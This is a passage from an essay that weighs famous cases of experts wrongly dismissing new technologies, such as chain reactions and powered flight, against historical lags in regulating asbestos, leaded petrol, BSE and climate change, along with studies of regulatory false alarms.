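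Other physicists were unenthusiastic. Szilard mentioned the idea to G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, two leading British physicists, and Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. In 1934, Szilard applied for a patent, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Their doubts were reasonable at the time. Szilard's favourite candidate was beryllium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction and had looked promising only because of an error in the published mass of helium. Parts of the patent also relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. On 21 December 1938 Szilard himself gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing the paper that led to the discovery of nuclear fission, the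 splitting of uranium by neutrons. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter. This supports Yudkowsky's explanation better than the Rutherford story does, because the man who had taken chain reactions most seriously stopped believing in them just before the discovery that made them possible.

The discovery of fission surprised nearly everyone, even though scientists had already discussed atomic energy widely, and Badash (1986) asks why. Szilard immediately wanted physicists to keep any further results from Germany, and asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to raise this with his colleague Enrico Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him to explain, he said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and when Fermi said ten per cent, Rabi replied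 that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

We know about this exchange from Szilard's recollection, which his wife recorded on tape about twenty years later. Campaigners still use it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells it in detail on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superhuman AI.

Fermi took the physics seriously. He had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already mentioned it at a meeting in Washington, but he doubted that each fission would cause enough further fissions to sustain it. If each fission causes an average of 1.01 more, one fission will have multiplied to about 21,000 after a thousand generations, but if the average is 0.99, the reaction dies out. Fermi later explained that a slightly higher or lower probability of releasing neutrons could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible.

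Fermi also set out to test the "remote possibility" that splitting uranium releases neutrons and that these could sustain a chain reaction. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon, and Fermi and Herbert Anderson confirmed the result in a separate experiment. Physicists had therefore settled the first part within weeks. They settled the second on 2 December 1942, when Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

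Szilard thought that he and Fermi had disagreed mainly about what it meant to be cautious. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions. Two people could disagree in this way even if they agreed exactly on how likely a chain reaction was.

### How officials responded to fission

Fermi recalls in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1* that physicists in the United States, including himself and Szilard, agreed privately to delay publishing their findings. The agreement soon collapsed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the discovery of the neutrons that March, and the Columbia physicists followed. Governments could therefore read about the prospect of a chain reaction in the open literature several months before the war.

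Fermi briefed a Navy committee in the spring of 1939, but nothing came of it. In July, Szilard asked the Navy to fund uranium research, and one of its advisers replied that this would be almost impossible. Szilard then went to Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium seemed almost certain to be achieved soon, but that powerful bombs were "much less certain" and might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

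The economist Alexander Sachs did not deliver the letter until October. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, which met on 21 October. The Army's representative told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale rather than weapons won wars. Eugene Wigner replied that in that case the Army's budget could be cut. The physicists got a promise of money for graphite, eventually $6,000, but it did not arrive until the following spring. Szilard recalled that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States was doing any experiments on whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

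In June 1940, Briggs called together a group of scientific advisers that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, but opened by announcing that he would dissolve the group at the end of the meeting. He was concerned that if the government spent half a million dollars and the project failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad if the advice had come from people who were not long-standing American citizens. By Szilard's account, this held up the work for another six months.

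Britain moved faster once it had a more specific warning. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made of the rare isotope uranium-235 would need only kilograms of material, where others had imagined tons of ordinary uranium. The government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate, with G. P. Thomson as chairman and Blackett among its members. Szilard had failed to interest either physicist years earlier, when the evidence was much weaker. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible, would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, and could be ready by the end of 1943.

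This was probably the most useful official forecast of the episode, yet Fye and Mullins would have marked it wrong, because their 30% rule would have allowed an error of about nine months and the first bombs were not ready until July 1945.

Briggs received the British findings and put them in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain in August 1941, discovered that the American committee had not seen them, and began lobbying other scientists. In October, 26 months after the date on Einstein's letter, Roosevelt ordered an urgent effort to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. He approved building one the following January.

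This is a short lag for a government, and the war no doubt helped. But for most of that time, officials had a correct warning from some of the best physicists in the world and did very little about it. Szilard was right about the technology, but he worried most about a German bomb, and Germany never came close to building one. Nobody in America could have known that in 1939.

Secrecy then made it much harder for outsiders to judge how close atomic bombs were. From 1940, the Columbia group withheld its measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbed, which would have been valuable to reactor designers, and other American physicists also stopped publishing on fission. Harry Truman was not told about the bomb while he was vice-president, and most people working on it did not know what they were making. The apparent lack of government work on atomic bombs in 1942 did not mean that they were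 far off. When the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, he concluded that the Americans were probably building a bomb and wrote to warn Stalin.

### Wilbur Wright and the sceptics of flight

Some of the scepticism about flight is easy to verify. In 1896, Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. But many other quotations are hard to trace. Ord describes a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought aeroplanes were impossible or decades away, but names none of them. Yudkowsky linked to an unsourced collection of quotations. Aird looked up the first and last quotations in that collection and could substantiate the first, but for the last he found only other pages repeating it without a source.

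The most striking example is Wilbur Wright, because he built the aeroplane. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, Wright said that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". They flew in December 1903. The remark fits what is known about the summer of 1901, when their new glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and made better tables. If Wright meant what he said, flight had looked fifty years away to him because of a problem he solved within a few months.

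Aird doubts that Wright meant it. Wright told the story seven years later, and it made his achievement sound more impressive. He could have invented or misremembered the remark, or made it in frustration after a bad week. Even if he was serious, he said it once, in private, in the middle of years of work on the problem, and he was not advising anyone else to give up.

### Can critics excuse any bad forecast?

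Aird had similar reservations about the nuclear examples. Ord writes in his main text that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the "very next morning" after Rutherford's denial, but concedes in a footnote that the timing is disputed. The BBC's *A Point of View* notes that Szilard told the story twice with slightly different details. Ord also concedes that the denial provoked Szilard to look for a way to prove it wrong. Aird thought this made Rutherford's error less surprising, because it was no coincidence that the discovery came a day later.

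One commenter replied that this made things worse. Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery, the commenter argued, so the story shows how unpredictable technology is. And if experts' denials regularly inspired discoveries, the dangers they dismissed most firmly would be the most worrying. The first point seems right, and Aird partly accepted it, but there is no evidence that denials regularly inspire discoveries.

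Aird correctly points out that Fermi may have been well calibrated and unlucky, and that we would need many more of his forecasts to find out. The outcome is still modest evidence that his estimate was too low, though not nearly enough to show that he was a bad forecaster. Fermi's 10% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast, and the outcome was five times as probable under the 50% forecast.

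Another commenter argued that the exact number didn't matter, because people who hear "remote possibility" will not prepare for a one-in-ten chance. If experts habitually use such words for probabilities of that size, listeners can't tell a very unlikely event from a serious possibility. Aird's answer was to ask for a number, as Rabi did, which works when someone thinks to ask and the expert is willing to answer. Yudkowsky also remembered Fermi saying, a year later, that useful power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. That would be a much worse forecast, but Yudkowsky had lost the citation.

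Aird also doubted that the atomic bomb's development was a good guide to AI, because companies were developing AI fairly openly in 2020. A commenter replied that companies could become more secretive by the time the important advances came, and that OpenAI had already begun to. Aird added that he knew of no evidence that ordinary people before Hiroshima thought atomic weapons were impossible or decades away.

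The most general objection was that Aird had given himself too much freedom to excuse failed forecasts. He could discount one because it influenced events, another because the expert expressed it badly, and a third because the expert made it in private. With enough such excuses, no forecast would ever count as a real failure. The commenter also doubted that these forecasts were any more flawed than the average twentieth-century forecast.

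This is a fair warning, although Aird had claimed only that the examples were weaker than they looked. A good safeguard is to apply the same standards to the successes. If we discount Wright's pessimism because he reported it years later, we should also discount Szilard's flash of insight at the traffic light, for which we have only his word. We can still credit Szilard with the idea, because he filed a patent application in 1934. Of the three denials, Rutherford's is the best documented, since newspapers printed it within days, while Fermi's and Wright's both depend on someone's memory.

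### What a handful of failures can establish

Aird's stronger objection, which would apply even if every quotation were perfect, is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose these cases because the experts were wrong. Suppose that eminent scientists have confidently denied the feasibility of 1,000 technologies. If they were wrong 1% of the time, there would be ten failures, and if they were wrong half the time, there would be 500. Someone looking for four good examples would find them in either case, so finding them is almost no evidence of how often such denials are wrong.

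If four denials were instead picked at random and all turned out to be wrong, that result would be about six million times more probable in the second world than in the first. How people chose the cases therefore matters much more than how few there are. Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had all used the same few stories. They may have copied one another, but he thought the overlap might also be a weak sign that clear-cut failures are hard to find. He admitted he had not searched for others.

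Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter, argued that if there have been only about a hundred technologies as important as aircraft and nuclear weapons, and those two took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of such technologies have done so. This minimum holds even though the cases were chosen because experts got them wrong, since any overlooked surprises could only raise the figure. But it depends on an agreed list of about a hundred technologies that includes both cases. It also assumes that both were surprises, and readers of physics journals had plenty of warning about fission in 1939, even if the public did not.

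The famous cases therefore show that a confident denial from the best experts doesn't settle the matter. Rutherford was as well qualified as anyone alive, and he was proved wrong about atomic power within a decade. We can't learn from these cases whether experts are wrong in this way 2% of the time or 50%, and that frequency largely determines how much a denial should reassure us. But we don't always need to know it before taking precautions. Rabi, for example, thought Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was already high enough to worry about.

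## How long have institutions taken to act on warnings that proved right?

President Roosevelt's government took about two years to respond seriously to the warning about uranium. Governments have taken much longer to act on warnings about many dangers in factories, petrol and food. The European Environment Agency published two volumes of histories of such delays, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013.

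*Twelve late lessons* draws together the 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume. The editors asked every contributor when someone gave the first credible scientific warning, what regulators and other responsible bodies did or failed to do about it and when, what the costs and benefits were, and what future decision-makers could learn. Contributors found the question about costs the hardest, because most of them were technical specialists rather than economists and because the people whom a hazard harms are often not the people who profit from it.

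In many of the cases it took decades for anyone to act effectively, and in some it took more than a century. The editors drew twelve lessons, including that regulators should monitor health and the environment over the long term, test a technology under the conditions in which people will use it, compare it with the alternatives, and listen to workers and residents as well as specialists. Regulators should also stay independent of the industries they regulate, and act when they have reasonable grounds for concern instead of waiting for a complete analysis.

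The second volume added older hazards such as leaded petrol and mercury, and newer technologies such as mobile phones, whose effects scientists still disputed. It also included a study of false alarms. The European Environment Agency chose the topics on the advice of its editors, its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy for occupational and environmental health. It deliberately picked authors who had been closely involved in their subjects. David Gee, who started the project, co-wrote the chapters on asbestos and leaded petrol, and had visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union's safety adviser. Their involvement probably made the authors harder on officials and companies than a neutral historian would have been, though it doesn't make Gee's dates wrong, and outside experts reviewed the chapters.

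A bigger limitation is how the cases were selected. As Cambridge Network points out, the first volume covered concerns that later evidence justified, so it can't show how often warnings are right. Nor can the cases be used to estimate the typical lag, because a book about late lessons is less likely to include hazards that governments dealt with promptly, as they did with the treaty to protect the ozone layer. But the volumes do document how long a delay can last and what officials were doing in the meantime.

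### Asbestos

Companies began mining white asbestos at Thetford, Canada, in 1879. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* dates the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were demonstrably dangerous. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles.

A year later, Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said ten people had been working in the room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. In 1906, Murray described the case to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases, but added that factories were now said to take considerable trouble to control the dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list. Nobody checked the patient's story or examined the factory's surviving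 workers. In the same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and most people ignored him too.

In 1917, the British Factory Department decided that there was too little evidence to justify further action on asbestos. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the conditions were harmful. The insurers had no better science than the department, but they would have had to pay claims if workers they covered became ill.

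Britain commissioned a proper health study in the late 1920s. Its investigators examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them and in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. These figures were probably underestimates, because the investigators examined only current employees and missed anyone who had left through illness. In 1931, 33 years after Deane's report, the government introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not protect the insulation workers and builders who handled the finished product. By 1968, inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them.

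By 1960, scientists had linked asbestos to two more diseases. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at an asbestos factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company had asked him to do the study, but its directors tried to stop him publishing it. In 1960, doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, yet the rules Britain introduced in 1969 took no account of either cancer.

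Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's warning. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not ban the remaining American uses until 2024, and some countries still mine and use asbestos.

Gee and Greenberg cite estimates that asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. They also cite a Dutch study, done for Greenpeace, which estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace had an interest in a large number. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the Dutch government could have spared most of the victims by acting as soon as the experts agreed, even if it had not believed a factory inspector in 1898.

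People had reasons to keep using asbestos. It prevented fires and improved brakes, and in 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But the journal badly underestimated the deaths and offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable. Many American oil refineries had already used mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s and 1950s.

### Leaded petrol

Physicians had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. In the early 1920s, General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and it began selling the additive with Standard Oil. Workers who made it soon fell ill, some hallucinating and becoming violent. According to *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, hundreds suffered lead poisoning and at least 17 died.

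The companies suspended sales of leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a one-day conference in Washington. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that many experts there warned of the likely effects on public health. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. An industry representative called the additive a gift of God. The historians Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *'Gift of God'*, found that public health officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the danger to protect the growing oil and car industries.

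The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which studied drivers and garage workers in Ohio for some months. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban at the time, but recommended further research in case harm appeared after longer exposure. The government did not fund that research. For the next four decades, much of the work on lead came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes him as the lead industry's designated spokesman.

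Kehoe found some lead in nearly everyone he tested, including people who lived far from traffic, and concluded that it was natural and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that these levels were common but not natural. People had been spreading lead for thousands of years, so even the apparently unexposed people Kehoe used for comparison were contaminated and carried much more lead than their distant ancestors.

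Japan was the first country to restrict the additive, and the United States followed in the 1970s, nearly fifty years after the conference. The United States acted partly for health reasons and partly because car makers were about to fit catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the EPA also issued rules on health grounds because it worried that someone might invent a converter without platinum, which would remove this argument against lead. Industry fought the rules as far as the Supreme Court and lost. Without the converter, American regulators might well have taken longer.

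Leaded petrol had left the American market by 1986, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, although a formal ban came only in 1996. The United Nations Environment Programme announced in August 2021 that Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, had stopped doing so. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

The Nation, an American magazine, estimated that about 68 million young children in the United States had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987, meaning exposures above a threshold. Most of them would never have had a diagnosis. Lead mainly harms children by slightly impairing their learning and behaviour, and Henderson had foreseen that a family doctor could hardly notice this in one child.

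### BSE

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British herds in feed containing the remains of other animals. In 1979 a Royal Commission had recommended minimum standards for processing such remains to prevent them from spreading infections. The incoming Conservative government dropped the plan as unnecessary. Nobody knows whether the standards would have prevented the epidemic.

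The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food acknowledged the first cases of BSE in November 1986. Its vets saw immediately that people might be able to catch the disease, though they thought this unlikely. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, the ministry then told its scientists not to discuss the disease with outsiders. In February 1988, its officials recommended slaughtering visibly sick cattle, which farmers were still selling for food, and compensating the owners. The minister refused because he wanted to know what savings would pay for the plan and thought it would damage exports. The government's Chief Medical Officer did not hear about BSE until March 1988.

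He insisted on an expert committee. At its first meeting, in June 1988, the committee told the ministry to keep sick cattle out of food. The same day, the ministry announced that it would ban feeding cattle and sheep remains to cattle and sheep. Compulsory slaughter began that August. In November 1989 the ministry also banned brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food.

The lag was two to three years, much shorter than for asbestos. The feed ban worked, but slowly, because the disease takes about five years to develop and feed mills kept contaminating cattle feed with the protein that they could still legally sell for pigs and poultry. New cases in cattle peaked in 1992. But between the committee's first meeting and the end of 1989, people ate an estimated 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period.

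The ministry then made things worse by claiming to be certain. In May 1990, its scientific advisers told it that nobody could rule out a risk to humans. In June, the minister told Parliament that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". After that, any new precaution would have looked like an admission that the beef had been unsafe. Officials had already agreed not to raise the danger of mechanically recovered meat, which often contained scraps of nerve tissue, because doing so would have exposed how arbitrary the existing controls were. Slaughterhouse staff also believed the reassurance. Inspectors making unannounced visits in 1995 found 48% of abattoirs breaking the offal rules.

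In March 1996 the British government announced that ten young people had a new form of the fatal brain disease Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, probably from exposure to BSE. The crisis was projected to cost British agricultural departments £4.2 billion by 2001, and exporters lost a trade worth £700 million a year. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone calculate that the government could have removed the visibly sick cattle in 1987 and early 1988 for about £1.5 million, but infected animals without symptoms would have stayed in the food supply.

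The worst forecasts were also wrong. When Van Zwanenberg and Millstone wrote, scientists thought there might eventually be anywhere from about a hundred more human cases to a million. In Britain, 178 people have died of variant CJD.

The ministry's motives remain in dispute. An official inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had been anxious to protect human health and had not favoured farmers over consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find this hard to reconcile with the inquiry's own evidence. The Independent reports that the agriculture ministry pressed ahead alone with the offal ban while the health department worried about frightening the public, which supports Phillips's conclusion. But Van Zwanenberg and Millstone add that meat and pet food companies had told the ministry they would remove the offal anyway, and that ministers did not want the companies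 to act first.

### Climate change

In 1986 officials could plausibly claim that they didn't know what BSE would do to people. They already had a much better forecast of global warming. In 1979 the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences to assess the evidence on carbon dioxide. Nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for a few days that summer and wrote a short report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*. They estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, and probably between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

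In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, still gave a best estimate of 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Four decades of research had narrowed the range, but the best estimate had not changed. A government that relied on Charney's number would therefore have been using essentially today's science. The number has not yet been fully tested against actual warming, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled and the full warming would take much longer to arrive.

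Oil companies also had good forecasts of global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected the projections that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003, many of which they had modelled themselves. Between 63% and 83% of the projections accurately predicted the warming that followed, and the average projection was about 0.2°C per decade. Over much of this period, the company publicly emphasised how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone, and its scientists published some of their work in journals. Their projections were about as accurate as those of academic and government scientists, so governments could have obtained similar forecasts elsewhere.

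Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 and agreed on binding targets for rich countries in 1997. Some countries have since cut their emissions a lot. Britain, for example, has roughly halved its own since 1990. But the world now emits about twice as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year as it did in 1979.

The lags in the four cases look like this.

| Hazard | Early warning | First official restriction | Lag | Later measures |
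|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931, dust rules for some factory work | 33 years | Full ban in 1999, after 101 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | Early 1970s, limits in Japan and the United States | Nearly 50 years | Last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021, after 96 years |
| BSE (Britain) | 1986 | 1988, feed ban and slaughter of sick cattle | 2 years | Offal ban in 1989; cattle over 30 months old kept out of food from 1996 |
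| Climate change | 1979 | National and regional limits from the 1990s onwards | No fall in global emissions after 47 years | — |

These lags depend heavily on the choice of dates. If we count the Royal Commission's advice as the first warning about BSE, the lag grows from two years to nine. For climate change, 1979 is a late starting point, since a scientific panel had already warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. The asbestos lag ends in 1931, with rules that the government hardly enforced. By a stricter standard for "effective", the British lag would be at least 70 years.

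### Why the warnings did not lead to action

In most of these cases, regulators asked for proof of harm before restricting anything. When a disease develops slowly, this can mean waiting until it is too late to help the people already exposed. Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, and lung cancer from asbestos appears after 20 to 25 years.

Falling exposure makes harm even harder to prove. Suppose a factory halves its dust in 1930. Any cancers caused by the lower level will start to appear around 1950, by which time the factory may have halved its dust again. The owners can then say that the sick workers were exposed to the earlier, higher level, and that nobody has shown that the new level is dangerous. They can repeat this argument every twenty years. Murray made a version of it in 1906, and Gee and Greenberg, who call the problem the "latency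 lacuna", found others making it for the rest of the century.

How much proof to require is also a political choice. The European Environment Agency describes a scale that runs from a scientifically based suspicion, through the balance of evidence, to proof beyond reasonable doubt. When Canada challenged the French ban on asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled in 2001 that trade law does not require a government setting health policy to follow the majority of scientists.

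Officials also treated a lack of evidence as a sign of safety when nobody had looked for any. The British government often said there was no evidence that cows passed BSE to their calves, but it did not begin research on this until 1989, and that research eventually showed that they did. Scientists did not start testing whether infected sheep remains could give cattle BSE until 1996. Under Goldberg's conditions, discussed earlier, a lack of evidence can be trusted only if someone competent is looking for it. Here, the ministry that cited the lack of evidence also controlled most of the research.

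Surviving workers also made asbestos seem safer than it was. In the 1980s, workers at British asbestos plants told Gee about retired colleagues who had spent decades in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party, but this overlooked those whom asbestos had killed. Deane had described the same mistake in 1898 and asked for mortality statistics to correct it.

Some regulators had a second job that conflicted with protecting the public. The British agriculture ministry was responsible for promoting farming and the food industry as well as keeping food safe. It chose its expert advisers carefully and kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, which normally investigated new diseases, out of its policy on BSE. By one medical officer's account, it feared that involving the service would suggest that people were at risk. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite a comparison of European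 responses to BSE. Countries where one institution both promoted the industry and protected consumers, such as Ireland, generally took fewer precautions than countries that split the two jobs, such as Austria.

That comparison is better evidence than most of the case histories because it includes countries that did better with the same disease, though they may have differed in other ways. If a historian studies only failures, almost anything the failures have in common can look like a cause, even if it was equally common among successes. For example, regulators with close ties to industry might sometimes act quickly, but a collection of delays would leave those cases out.

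Producers caused some of the delay deliberately. Asbestos companies funded research and suppressed unwelcome results, according to the British Safety Council's *Climate change*. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos cartels tried to slow the spread of substitutes. In the 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency blames "irresponsible corporations" for most of the harm in its historical chapters. BSE fits this pattern poorly, because it was mostly the government that withheld information and exaggerated its confidence, while pet food makers were ready to act first.

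Companies and politicians had less reason to hurry because most of the harm and expense of waiting would fall on other people. Turner Brothers, Britain's main asbestos firm, made almost £9 million in its best year, 1965, while it was paying some of its workers' widows £1 a week. In 1994 the company arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims, but by then different managers were in charge. Workers also had a reason to keep quiet, since they needed the jobs. The minister who refused in 1988 to pay for slaughtering sick cattle would have had to find the money in that year's budget, whereas his successors paid most of the £4.2 billion.

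Sometimes somebody knew about a danger but the decision-makers didn't. The European Environment Agency finds examples of this in most of its cases, and distinguishes it from a danger that nobody knows about. Better communication can get existing knowledge to decision-makers, but finding an unknown danger takes research. Neither would have helped much with leaded petrol, because the Surgeon General heard the warnings in person.

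### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a general explanation for late action in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can change or stop it fairly easily, but it doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built factories, jobs and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

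Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, replaced more obviously dangerous substances and seemed almost inert. The idea that they could destroy the ozone layer had not occurred to regulators until scientists proposed it in 1974, when manufacturers were already using CFCs all over the world. The European Environment Agency accepts that some costly consequences in its case studies could not have been foreseen.

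Leaded petrol and asbestos fit the dilemma much less well. By May 1925, leaded petrol had been on sale for about two years, the companies had suspended sales, and eminent experts were predicting the harm. The government could have stopped it cheaply and had good reason to. Deane's warning about asbestos also came early, within twenty years of the first mining at Thetford. If the dilemma fully explained the delays, governments would have acted on these early warnings. Its second half helps explain why the delay then lasted so long, since by the 1960s oil companies and car makers had designed fuel and engines around lead.

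In 1986 the British government didn't know whether people could catch BSE, and eliminating the disease would already have meant slaughtering almost the entire national herd, at a cost of perhaps £12–15 billion. But it had much cheaper ways to reduce the risk. When climate scientists gave their warning, the world already depended on fossil fuels, so by the time governments understood the danger, they could no longer avoid it cheaply.

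Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies they could later correct or abandon at low cost, and to keep alternatives available. The European Environment Agency's lessons include similar advice, but its editors also think that regulators can spot some warning signs without knowing what the harm will be. Chemists knew from the start that CFCs were artificial, long-lasting and likely to spread everywhere. They could have worked out from this that any problem CFCs caused would take many years to go away, even though they could not have predicted a hole in the ozone layer.

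## How often have warnings been false alarms, and when have institutions acted in time?

The European Environment Agency's histories are mostly about warnings that governments should have heeded sooner. While preparing the first volume, the editors also looked for precautions that had proved unnecessary and asked industry representatives to suggest some, but they found no example strong enough to include. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions sewage sludge dumping in the North Sea and the year-2000 computer bug as possible subjects for later study.

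R. L. Maynard, who reviewed the European Environment Agency's first volume for a medical journal, wondered how anyone could recognise an unnecessary precaution. A company may abandon a promising drug because of a worrying laboratory test. Since no patient takes the drug, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

### The search for needless rules

The dispute is about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on a risk of significant harm before anyone has proved it will occur. Critics say the principle leads to rules against imaginary dangers. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 examples that critics and others had put forward. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had published the original analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental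 Health* (2007).

A case counted as a false positive only if it met two conditions. First, regulators had suspected a risk and taken some measure against it, such as a ban or a warning label; deciding to do more research did not count. Second, later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the suspected risk did not exist.

Hansen and Tickner found their cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books. For each case, they looked first for a verdict from an international scientific body, then for one from a national agency, and used individual studies only if they found neither. Their conclusions were as follows.

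| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| People raised an alarm, but nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

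All four false positives were American. In 1971, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the harvest. The fungus returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. In 1977, the government required warning labels on saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not cause bladder cancer in people.

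The third case was food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It allowed no new uses until the 1980s. International reviews have since found irradiated food safe to eat. The last case was a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976.

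### How much the count proves

Four of the 88 alleged overreactions, about 5%, met a strict definition of a false positive. This does not mean that 5% of all warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but they did not count false negatives or sample from all the warnings that regulators receive.

The critics' lists could be biased in either direction. Critics who want to embarrass regulators have a reason to include weak examples, which lowers the share that hold up when checked. But critics can list only the cases they have heard of, so they will miss most of Maynard's abandoned drugs.

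The 32 undecided cases also make the false-positive rate very uncertain. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false positives, one case in eight was a false positive. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false positives too, the total would be 36 out of 88, or 41%.

Hansen and Tickner left out alarms that had not led to regulation because they wanted to know whether precaution leads to needless rules. An estimate of how often warnings are wrong would have to include most of these alarms. However, at least one of the excluded alarms was justified. It concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and bankrupted its manufacturer.

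Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and his colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks as real. For instance, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. These criteria could make a non-existent risk look real, and might explain why Hansen and his colleagues found so few false positives.

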